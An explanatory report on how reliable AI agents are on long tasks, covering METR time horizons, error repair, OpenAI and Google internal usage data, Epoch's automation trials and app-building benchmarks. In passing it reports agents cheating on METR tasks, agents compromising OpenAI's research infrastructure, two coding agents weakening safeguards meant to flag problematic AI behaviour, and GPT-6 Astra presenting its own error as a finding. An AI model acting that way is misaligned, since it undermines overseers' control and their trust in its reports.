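If the model is right and the failure rate can be no higher than 1%, an agent that can often do two days of work still needs someone to check any task longer than 15 minutes.

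### Testing the model on GPT-5

METR estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. From that figure, the constant-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's estimate was only 25 minutes. In June 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, or over 270 hours if cheating counted as success, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

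That is weak evidence against the constant-rate model, because the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes. But other AI models show a similar gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant rate predicts a factor of about three. The AI models attempted largely the same tasks, so their results are not independent.

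Part of the explanation is how METR calculates a horizon. It gives an agent several runs at each task and marks every run as a pass or a fail. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of people who completed it. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the current set, that figure was missing or unreliable, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out, and METR relies on an expert's estimate instead. It then fits a logistic curve to the results:

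success = 1 ÷ [1 + (T/h)^β]

Fitting the curve gives two numbers for each agent, the 50% horizon h and a slope β. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so for the same h, a flatter curve (smaller β) means a shorter 80% horizon. Anything that flattens the curve can therefore make an agent look less reliable on shorter tasks than it is.

In a March 2026 note, METR described several causes of flattening, including a mistake in its own calculation. Until that month, the calculation had penalized steep slopes, which generally lowered 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes predates the correction, and METR's 50% and 80% horizons for the model imply a slope of about 0.8. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) refitted METR's original data by a different method and got a slope of 1.11 for GPT-5. With that slope and the same 50% horizon,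 the 80% horizon would be 39 minutes. Much of the gap between 25 and 44 minutes may therefore come from the fit rather than from how GPT-5 fails.

Occasional failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve, because the logistic formula predicts almost certain success on a task that takes a person a few seconds. To measure the effect, METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Errors in the task lengths flatten the curve too. METR found that 80% of individual human timings were within about a factor of three of the true length, and thought that correcting for this noise might raise 80% horizons by around 20%, though that estimate is very uncertain.

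### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The constant-rate model implies that GPT-5 should have roughly an even chance on every task that takes a person about two hours. At the success rates predicted by the constant-rate model, with six runs per task, all the runs should have agreed on fewer than one task in ten.

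A mixture of easy and hard tasks flattens the curve of success rate against task length, even if the failure rate is constant within each task. The hard tasks lower the success rate at short lengths, and the easy ones keep it up at long lengths. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of its tasks and 40 minutes on the others. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 110 minutes and its 80% horizon is 26 minutes, whereas a single constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 35 minutes.

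Researchers disagree about how much this matters for METR's estimates. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, modelled the spread of difficulty and calculated an 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with the roughly 15 minutes METR had reported. METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects the spread because it uses every task of a given length. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons for recent agents about twice as long as METR's. Moss accepted the correction about METR's method but not the higher estimates. Because statisticians disagree about whether the published figures are too high or too low, a difference of 19 minutes for one model doesn't justify much theorising.

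Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI models and found that it barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rises steadily above that. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's estimated horizon at 80% success is near the top of the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in the success rate can move the estimate by many minutes.

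For someone deciding what to delegate, it matters whether an agent's failures are spread evenly or concentrated in certain tasks. If an agent always succeeds at a particular third of two-hour tasks, a person who can recognise those tasks in advance can leave it to work on them alone, whatever its average success rate. A time horizon doesn't measure how well people can recognise such tasks.

### Does the risk change as a task goes on?

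Ord has since abandoned the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. Its shape parameter equals 1 when the failure rate is constant and is lower when the rate falls over time. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If this analysis is right, an agent that has survived the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first.

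A failure rate that falls during a task would make success on very long tasks more likely, but it would also make high reliability harder to reach. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, a 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to a 99% horizon of about 50 seconds, compared with 14 minutes at a constant failure rate. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does, although both fit the data about equally well, and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish them, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

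Zhao showed in November 2026 that the curves cannot establish a falling failure rate. A pool of tasks can produce the same pattern when the risk within each task is constant, as in the mixture of eight-hour and 40-minute half-lives, or even when the risk rises. Ord had raised the possibility of such mixing in a 2025 footnote. Repeated runs of the same task help to distinguish bad luck from a task that is hard for that agent. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

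When Zhao used the repeated runs, no model showed clear evidence of a failure rate that falls during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, which include GPT-5, the results pointed to a rising rate. In the newer data, the results pointed to a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The rising rate might come from errors that build on earlier errors, or from longer tasks being harder for an AI than their length suggests. METR's data can't separate these explanations, because each task appears at only one length. An experiment that gave agents shorter and longer versions of the same task could separate them.

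RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks that METR released in 2024, compared people and agents at different time limits. The best agents of the time scored higher than human experts when both had two hours, but lower when both had eight. Compounding errors are probably only part of the explanation, since these tasks reward improvement on a numerical score and one bad experiment need not ruin the result. (Abandoning a failed approach in an open-ended project is a matter of research judgement as well as reliability.)

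That lead did not last on the same tasks. METR counts a RE-Bench run as a pass if it matches the average score of experts who worked for seven to nine hours. Claude Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of its runs on four of the five current tasks. Its successor, Opus 4.6, passed every run on three of those four and 86% on the fourth. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the tasks. Part of the improvement may be specific to this kind of work, since METR observed that Opus 4.6 does particularly well on optimisation tasks.

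### Agents that repair their own errors

The compounding argument is weaker when an agent can fix some of its own errors, as when it runs its program, sees it crash and fixes the bug. If it repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, the chance that a step spoils the task falls from 1% to 1% × (1 − r). Repairing half of them raises success on the 100-step task from 37% to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. To reach 99%, the agent would have to repair about 99% of its errors.

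METR's time horizons already reflect agents' ability to correct their own mistakes, because agents can test and change their work during a run. Agents have become better at this, which is one reason the horizons have grown. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that, in samples of failed runs, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31, while OpenAI's later o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, though o1's failures were on harder tasks.

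*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how often agents repair their own errors. The study collected 1,259 records of agents working on websites and in desktop applications. Two AI models helped identify 1,403 errors, and three researchers checked the models' labels. The agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks without outside help. In the 100-step example, those repair rates would raise the success rate to 64% and 51%. Half of the repairs took no more than two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78.

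Repair rates differed between models. On desktop tasks where all three tested models had made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%. Small models do much worse. *ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to recover, reports that in a preliminary test Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, recovered from only 19% of its erroneous steps.

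Repairing only some errors may not be enough to complete a task. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. This result would be expected from the compounding argument if one remaining error is usually enough to make a task fail. The comparison doesn't prove that repair caused the successes, since errors are probably easier to repair on easier tasks.

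An agent also needs a sign that something is wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, concludes that models do not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. In one experiment it describes, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%. A plausible reason is that a better model makes fewer easy mistakes, and those that remain are harder for it to notice. If so, agents may not correct a larger share of their errors as they improve.

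*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested agents on a hidden chain in which they had to inspect each link to find the next. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with two or four links, but its success rate fell to 67% with eight and 27% with 16. If the failure rate per link were constant, 67% with eight links would mean 45% with 16. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered after a first error and that, on long tasks, their average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Shortening the record of earlier work made the decline steeper. The tasks were artificial and the models are now old and weak, so the figures do not describe current agents. The experiment still shows how errors can do more damage than a constant failure rate would predict.

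To recover from an error, an agent must be able to undo it as well as notice it. An agent that has overwritten the only copy of a data file may understand what went wrong and still be unable to continue. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents software that lets an agent return to an earlier state, and reports that this improved success on long tasks with several models. Returning to a saved state makes the retry in the checkpoint calculation realistic, but it can't take back an email or recover a chemical sample.

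When an agent can fix many of its own errors, a person who stops it at every error will often interrupt it unnecessarily. Duan and colleagues built a system that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will fix it alone. The system flagged 59% to 75% of the errors the agent never fixed, depending on the model, but about 30% of its warnings were for errors the agent later fixed. They did not test whether intervening at those moments would have prevented the task from failing.

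## How often people step in during real research work

METR's tasks, like those in most experiments on people and agents, have clear instructions and a fixed standard of success. Work that a laboratory actually needs often has neither, and the person who asked for it may change their mind halfway through. The most detailed records of how agents handle such work come from the companies that build the agents, which have a stake in the results but also have logs that nobody else can see.

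### OpenAI's two reports

In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how its research staff had used coding agents since January. Success rates had generally risen at several levels of difficulty, but people still often intervened. Over the previous six months, they had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

This figure covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out those where a person stepped in and the work still failed. It also counts a task with one short hint the same as a task with an afternoon of corrections.

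The agents' total running time also grew. Until June it was below the total working time of the research staff, but by mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, including the hours of agents that other agents had started. One agent per person, running day and night, would accumulate about as much. Fortune (2026) described the figure as "more than three days of research output" for each day that people work, but OpenAI had measured only running time. An agent may add many hours but contribute little if it waits all night for a training run, and a two-hour job finished in ten minutes adds hardly any running time.

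OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. That category grew over the following months, and technical help and monitoring of training runs also grew notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. People still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

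Agents reduced researchers' need for help from colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. Counting interventions in agents' work misses this change because the help had gone to other people.

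In its second report, in November, OpenAI looked at where agents' performance remained uneven and estimated how often they finish a task without intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents did so in October on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

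It would be a mistake to read the other 54% or 65% as failures, because they include tasks that agents finished with help. If *u* is the share of all tasks completed without help and *s* is the share completed with or without it, the share of successes that involved a person is

1 − u/s

For the longer tasks in October, the unassisted rate *u* is 35%. If agents and people together completed 70% of those tasks, half of the successes involved a person. If they completed 90%, 61% did. We can't tell from the unassisted rate alone whether people helped finish most of the remaining tasks or gave up on most of them.

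### From monitoring training runs to writing inference code

The averages cover very different kinds of work. Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI's estimate of unassisted success was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users. A web summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, turned the 25% figure into a claim that agents fail 75% of such tasks, the misreading described above.

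A plausible reason for the difference is that someone monitoring a run looks for familiar signs of trouble, such as a crashed machine or a sudden jump in the error curve. Monitoring may also be easier because nothing goes wrong during most checks, in which case an agent that always reports "no problem" will usually be correct. The 79% doesn't show how often agents caught the problems that did occur. Inference code, by contrast, has to fit into a large existing system, run fast on expensive chips and leave the model's answers unchanged. An agent can meet two of these requirements and still need a person to point out the third.

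Researchers' comments suggest that quality was a problem even when agents delivered something. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews for the November report in which researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", slang for plausible-looking output of poor quality. Code that runs but that a colleague has to rewrite before anyone can build on it would fit the complaint, as would a confident conclusion based on a broken experiment.

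The interviewees said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

Researchers still valued the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but people who spent most of their day repairing agents' mistakes would probably not have offered so much.

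They were also using agents far more than in the summer:

| Measure of agent use | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running time per human workday or researcher | 3.1 agent-workdays | 5.7 agent-workdays |
| Daily use by the median researcher, at list prices | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile, at list prices | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |

The monetary value of the median researcher's use roughly quadrupled, while running time less than doubled. OpenAI cautioned that higher spending can reflect a switch to more expensive models or changes in how models and their scaffolds behave, as well as more activity. Neither running time nor spending measures how much useful research people produced.

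Anthropic has published a different measure of its own work. The Rundown AI reports that the company's model Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development there in August, up from less than 1% in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. A task can therefore count as led by Claude even if people stepped in several times, whereas a single intervention removes a task from OpenAI's unassisted successes. Anthropic's index weights tasks by the human time they would take, and some of its ratings come from Claude itself. (METR, in a separate assessment, judged that AI help probably explains most of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress.)

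### How OpenAI estimated difficulty and success

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to sort records of other agents' work. For each task, the classifier estimated how long a person would have needed and looked for evidence of whether the work had succeeded. OpenAI didn't time people doing the same tasks or check the results against an answer key. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and its chart of success over time also omits points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated the method for its November report, which compared March with October, so the figures in the two reports aren't directly comparable.

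Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can greatly distort the reported success rate. If 60 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and 30 of those succeed, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on the other 40 tasks. The missing tasks are unlikely to be a random sample. A bug fix usually has a clear outcome, because the program either works afterwards or it doesn't, but when a researcher asks an agent to find out why a model behaves strangely, the session may end with a plausible explanation that nobody tests. If such exploratory work is more often uncertain, the figures mostly describe the research that is easiest to verify.

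The time estimates are probably even less certain than METR's human timings. If a classifier's estimate for a three-hour job is off by a factor of two, the job will be put in the four-to-eight-hour group or the group below two hours.

Such errors may help explain why success fell so little with length. Under Ord's constant failure rate, an agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks should complete about 21% (0.46 × 0.46) of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI's estimate was 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, but the estimate was 13%. Misjudged lengths would make the two groups' success rates look more similar. Researchers may also hand over a six-hour task only when they expect the agent to succeed, and do other tasks of that length themselves.

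### What researchers choose to delegate

METR gives every model much the same tasks, while each researcher at OpenAI decides what to hand over to agents. Those decisions change as people learn what agents are good at, so OpenAI warned that its comparison between March and October does not isolate improvements in the models.

The rates for the two kinds of work show how large the effect could be. If researchers delegated only inference code, agents would finish 25% of the tasks without help. If 39% of the tasks were monitoring and the rest inference code, agents would finish

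0.39 × 79% + 0.61 × 25% ≈ 46%

without having improved at either. That is almost the whole of the recorded rise. The example is extreme, since real researchers delegate many kinds of work and the two rates aren't limited to tasks of two to four hours, but it shows that better delegation alone can produce a big improvement in the average.

Changes in what researchers delegate can also hide a model's progress. Suppose an agent completes 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and four in five tasks are easy. Its overall rate is 60%. A new model completes 85% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, so researchers give it more hard tasks, which now make up three in five. The overall rate drops to 58%, although the new model is better at both kinds of task. In OpenAI's September data, researchers did hand over longer and higher-level work as the year went on. Grouping tasks by length removes part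 of this effect, but two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty.

On July 20, midway through the period, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its training environments and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Teams had to reorganise their work, which probably changed what they asked agents to do. A count of interventions per task would not include the pause, although it was a far more important human decision than any hint in a coding session.

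### When an intervention isn't a rescue

An intervention may simply express a preference. A researcher who asks for a logarithmic axis on a correct chart has intervened, but the task would have succeeded anyway. Approving Claude's work is also an intervention, even if the work is already correct. The Rundown AI recounts an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer's answer counts as an intervention because it is a decision made during the task.

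For this reason, the September finding doesn't mean that more than half of the successful longer tasks would have failed without intervention. To find out how many would have, OpenAI could let a random sample of tasks continue without it and compare the results. Researchers with deadlines would probably object, so the company could instead copy the agent's workspace when someone steps in, let the copy continue alone, and compare the two outcomes.

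A lack of intervention also doesn't prove that the agent needed none. In October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once, and someone following four agents will miss things they would have noticed with one. According to an OpenAI incident report from October 20, mentioned by EconoTimes, two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent can complete its task while doing damage elsewhere that a measure of task success would not capture.

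Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of scientific task, they did so more often when the request called for greater expertise.

The one-third figure is a share of requests, while OpenAI's "more than half" is a share of tasks, which can include several requests. If each request has a one-in-three chance of a follow-up, independently of the others, a task of two requests has a 56% chance of at least one, and a task of five has an 87% chance. The work also differs, since more than half of the average scientist's messages concerned reading and writing rather than the kind of work an agent does when it builds and tests software for hours. Liao and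 colleagues, who all work for or with OpenAI, also could not see every correction in the chat records, because a scientist who spots a wrong formula may fix it in the manuscript.

### Google's internal figures

Google released data on its own use of AI in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document describing the model. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths in these data, and in OpenAI's, with the time horizons that the models' benchmark scores would predict. At 80% success, the predicted horizon was 41 times as long as the one observed at Google and 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI. At these ratios, if benchmarks suggested that an agent could do ten-hour tasks with 80% reliability, it would do tasks of about 15 minutes at Google and 18 minutes at OpenAI with the same reliability.

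Naam considers this evidence against forecasts of very rapid progress, an argument that depends on what each kind of horizon measures. Two companies with different models and staff both found their agents much less dependable on internal work than benchmarks would suggest, which is more useful for understanding how often people step in. Part of the gap may come from differences in counting. If someone at OpenAI interrupts an agent to ask for a different chart, the task no longer counts as an unassisted success, but nobody makes such requests during a benchmark.

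### Epoch AI tries to automate its own jobs

A more direct way to find out whether people are still needed is to give an agent an employee's work and judge the result as the employer would. Epoch AI, the research group that devised the list of research phases OpenAI uses, has done this with its own staff's tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

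Epoch had run an earlier round in October, also with six models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics, coding, analysing data, planning research projects and drafting short research articles. To do them, a model had to gather background information and use tools, as Epoch's staff do. The evaluators marked the output against a rubric listing the points on which they would judge a human colleague's work. A model's score was the share of points it met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

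The best two models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not put them 65% of the way to automation, since the points they met may have been the easy ones. Every output would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. The remaining distance is also larger than it looks because a perfect score requires meeting every point in the same attempt. On a hypothetical rubric of 20 independent points, an agent would have to meet each point about 97% of the time to get a perfect score on half its attempts.

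One of the faults shows how an agent's error can turn into a false finding. In a small pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, the limit on how much text each model could produce, so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code had worked and the percentage was real, so an automatic test of whether the experiment ran and produced numbers would have passed it. To catch the error, a person would have had to ask why so many answers were empty.

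Other faults involved judgement and taste. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer given the same task made a simple one. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to infer a pattern from examples.

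Epoch's standard is demanding. In the Workspace-Bench tests, people working with agents met 80.7% of the criteria, so they would also have failed a requirement of 100%, although the two rubrics are not equivalent. Human colleagues also get comments on their first drafts, and an output that needs ten minutes of correction can be worth having even if it fails. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such outputs can be helpful, but someone still has to find and fix each mistake.

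Epoch also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable result on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining set will always be work that AI cannot yet do to an employee's standard. The November result is therefore good evidence that people are still needed for those tasks, but weaker evidence of how much of Epoch's work those tasks make up.

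### Three reasons for stepping in

None of these data show why people intervened, and the reason determines whether a better model would make the intervention unnecessary. Emami and colleagues classify feedback by type, but a researcher might give the same guidance because the agent lacked a fact, because it made a mistake, or because the researcher now wants something else.

The experiment on training a small language model with short texts first illustrates all three. While the agent prepares the data, the researcher remembers a colleague mentioning over lunch that one of the text collections contains copies of the test texts, which nobody has written down. When the researcher tells the agent to leave that collection out, they are supplying missing context. A more capable model might have searched for duplicates by itself, but it could not have known about the conversation. Better notes,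 or an agent that asks at the start about known problems with the data, would help more here than a better model.

The agent then makes the comparison unfair by matching the number of texts instead of the number of words. The files contained all the information it needed, so this is a wrong result and the researcher's correction counts as a rescue. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of the empty answers at Epoch is another such case. More capable models and independent checks should both make these interventions rarer.

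Once the comparison is fair, sorted texts help a little at the start of training and not at all by the end. The researcher loses interest in cheaper training and asks whether the early gain would be useful for models that have to learn from very little text. This is a change of direction. The agent made no mistake and lacked no information, since the researcher had no such plan before seeing the result. Faster and more reliable agents could make these changes more common, because researchers would see more results that might change their minds.

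Many doubtful cases can be settled by first asking whether the agent's work satisfied the original request, including requirements that any competent colleague would have understood. If it did, the person has changed direction or expressed a preference. Otherwise, the result was wrong if the agent could have found what it needed in the material it had access to, and context was missing if it couldn't. "Use the other dataset" could fall into any of these three categories, so a classifier that sees only the researcher's message would often guess wrongly. It would also need the original request and the files available to the agent at the time.

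Sorting interventions this way would make OpenAI's figures much more informative. Suppose people step in on 60 of 100 tasks, 30 times to correct a wrong result, 15 times to supply context and 15 times to change direction. A new model that makes half as many mistakes would reduce the total only to 45, and if quicker results led to ten more changes of direction, the total would rise to 55. Someone looking only at the total would conclude that people were needed almost as much as before, even though the number of corrections had halved.

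## Building a whole product from a single prompt

In single-prompt generation, someone asks an AI for a complete working product in one instruction and gives no later guidance. The agent has to build from whatever that instruction contained, whereas a researcher who follows an agent's work can supply a missing fact or change direction after seeing a result. Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vibe Code Bench* that building a whole product this way is the biggest promise of "vibe coding", slang for describing software in ordinary language and leaving the code to an AI. It could let people with no technical training build entire applications.

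The main difficulty is that a short prompt contains only a small part of the specification, the full set of written and unwritten requirements that the result must meet.

### What a clinic's prompt leaves open

Suppose the owner of a physiotherapy clinic gives an agent this prompt: "Build a booking app for my clinic. Patients should be able to book, move and cancel appointments online." The agent could produce a first version within an hour, but it would have to decide dozens of things the owner didn't mention.

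| Choice | What an agent can guess | What it could ask | What only use will reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data model | An appointment has a patient, a therapist and a time | Do some treatments need a particular room? | Parents book for three children with one email address |
| Permissions | Patients can't see each other's bookings | Can receptionists read the reason for a visit? | A substitute therapist needs access for one day |
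| Privacy | The app should encrypt patients' data | How long must the clinic keep its records? | Reminders appear on a phone that a family shares |
| Failure handling | Two patients can't book the same slot | If a payment succeeds but the booking fails, who phones the patient? | During an outage, staff take bookings on paper that later clash |
| Hosting | An ordinary cloud service is enough | Who owns the account and pays the bill? | Everyone books at eight on Monday and the app slows down |
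| Upkeep | The app needs regular backups | Who installs security updates? | The clinic's calendar provider changes its software and appointments stop syncing |

An agent can safely assume that a booking system should prevent double bookings, because nearly all of them do. The owner could say in a few seconds who may read the reason for a visit. If the agent guesses wrong instead, it may build an app that works perfectly but exposes medical information to the wrong people. The owner couldn't have covered the shared phone in a longer prompt, because it hadn't come up yet and nobody at the clinic knew about it.

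Wrong guesses accumulate like errors in a long task. Suppose the prompt leaves 30 choices open, and the agent has a 99% chance of guessing correctly on each of 20 and a 70% chance on each of the other ten. It gets all 30 right in only about 2% of attempts. If it asks about the ten doubtful ones and the owner answers correctly, the success rate rises to 82%. Many wrong guesses are harmless or easy to fix, so an app with a few of them may still be useful, but asking ten questions takes little effort for that much improvement.

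Real requests are often more careful than the clinic owner's. *WebCoderBench* (2026) collected 1,572 requests for web applications from real users and rated 764 as clear, 730 as intermediate and 78 as vague, though the researchers had first filtered the data, which may have removed some of the worst requests. A clear request can still be incomplete. For example, "Let patients cancel online" leaves open whether they can cancel ten minutes before the appointment.

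Even specialists struggle to write everything down. To create *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a set of 100 specifications for the visible part of web applications, researchers interviewed more than 30 engineers and data analysts at the Chinese retailer JD.com, and three reviewers with experience in such work checked the results. A coding model then built each application and people tried it by hand. Some gaps in the specifications were only found at this stage, and the researchers had to revise the text again. The finished specifications have between 11 and 52 criteria each, for applications with no database and no connection to other systems, both of which the clinic's app would need.

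*Asuka-Bench* (2026) is designed to measure how well agents cope with missing requirements. The agent receives only an underspecified request but is graded against a fuller requirements document that it never sees, with about 16 evaluation tasks per document. Where the request omits a requirement, the agent does well only if it guesses what the document contains.

### From a demonstration to something people rely on

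Reports of AI building "a working app" from one prompt can refer to a demonstration, a program that passes tests, or a product that people rely on. A demonstration has to work once, on a path its maker chose. A program that passes tests works in the cases the test writers thought of. A product has to work for strangers with real data, month after month, and someone must be able to repair and change it.

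Agents can now produce demonstrations easily. For *Vibe Code Bench*, run by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, models built "Zeeter", a site where users write short messages, follow each other and like or comment on posts. Anyone can open the resulting sites in a browser, and Vals AI changed only their network settings. It makes no guarantees about security, so it asks visitors not to enter sensitive personal data or reuse a password.

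*Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* (Krishnan, 2025) describes a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can build an application from scratch, which existing tests of coding ability rarely covered. An agent receives a non-technical description of under one page and has up to five hours to build the application. A second AI agent then clicks through 20 to 60 tests, such as signing up or submitting a form. A test passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed.

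On November 11, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 93.77%, taking about 41 minutes and $22 per application. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 20.09% on the same version of the benchmark. Cheaper models have improved too. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 87.73% at a cost of 58 cents.

A single failed test can mean that an application has a broken feature, so a score of 94% doesn't mean that 94% of the applications work. Vals AI reports that no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test.

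The descriptions are also much better than most people's prompts. Product managers and software engineers reviewed each one several times. In February 2026, Vals AI revised them to explain how signing in should work and to clarify some of the tested features. The benchmark also gives the agent a working database, a payment service in test mode and an email service, with all the access keys set up. The clinic's owner would have to arrange these. The benchmark therefore shows that agents have become very good at building what a carefully written page describes, but it doesn't test hosting or upkeep.

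Passing tests also doesn't show that anyone would want to maintain the code. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at a time when agents were much weaker, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then inspected 15 of the submissions and found none ready to merge into the project's main code. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on an average task.

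METR's larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes, mixed with human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know which were which, and they rejected about a third of the human-written ones. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that they would reject roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected AI changes had poor style, but others broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

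METR doesn't regard this as proof of a limit in ability, because the agents had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the work. The maintainers were in effect judging the single-prompt format as well as the models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped using in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reason as contamination, meaning that models had probably seen the problems or their solutions in training. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* adds that the written description, the accepted code and the tests for such tasks often don't match, because people had worked out the details in long discussions. An agent given only the description therefore lacks part of the specification.

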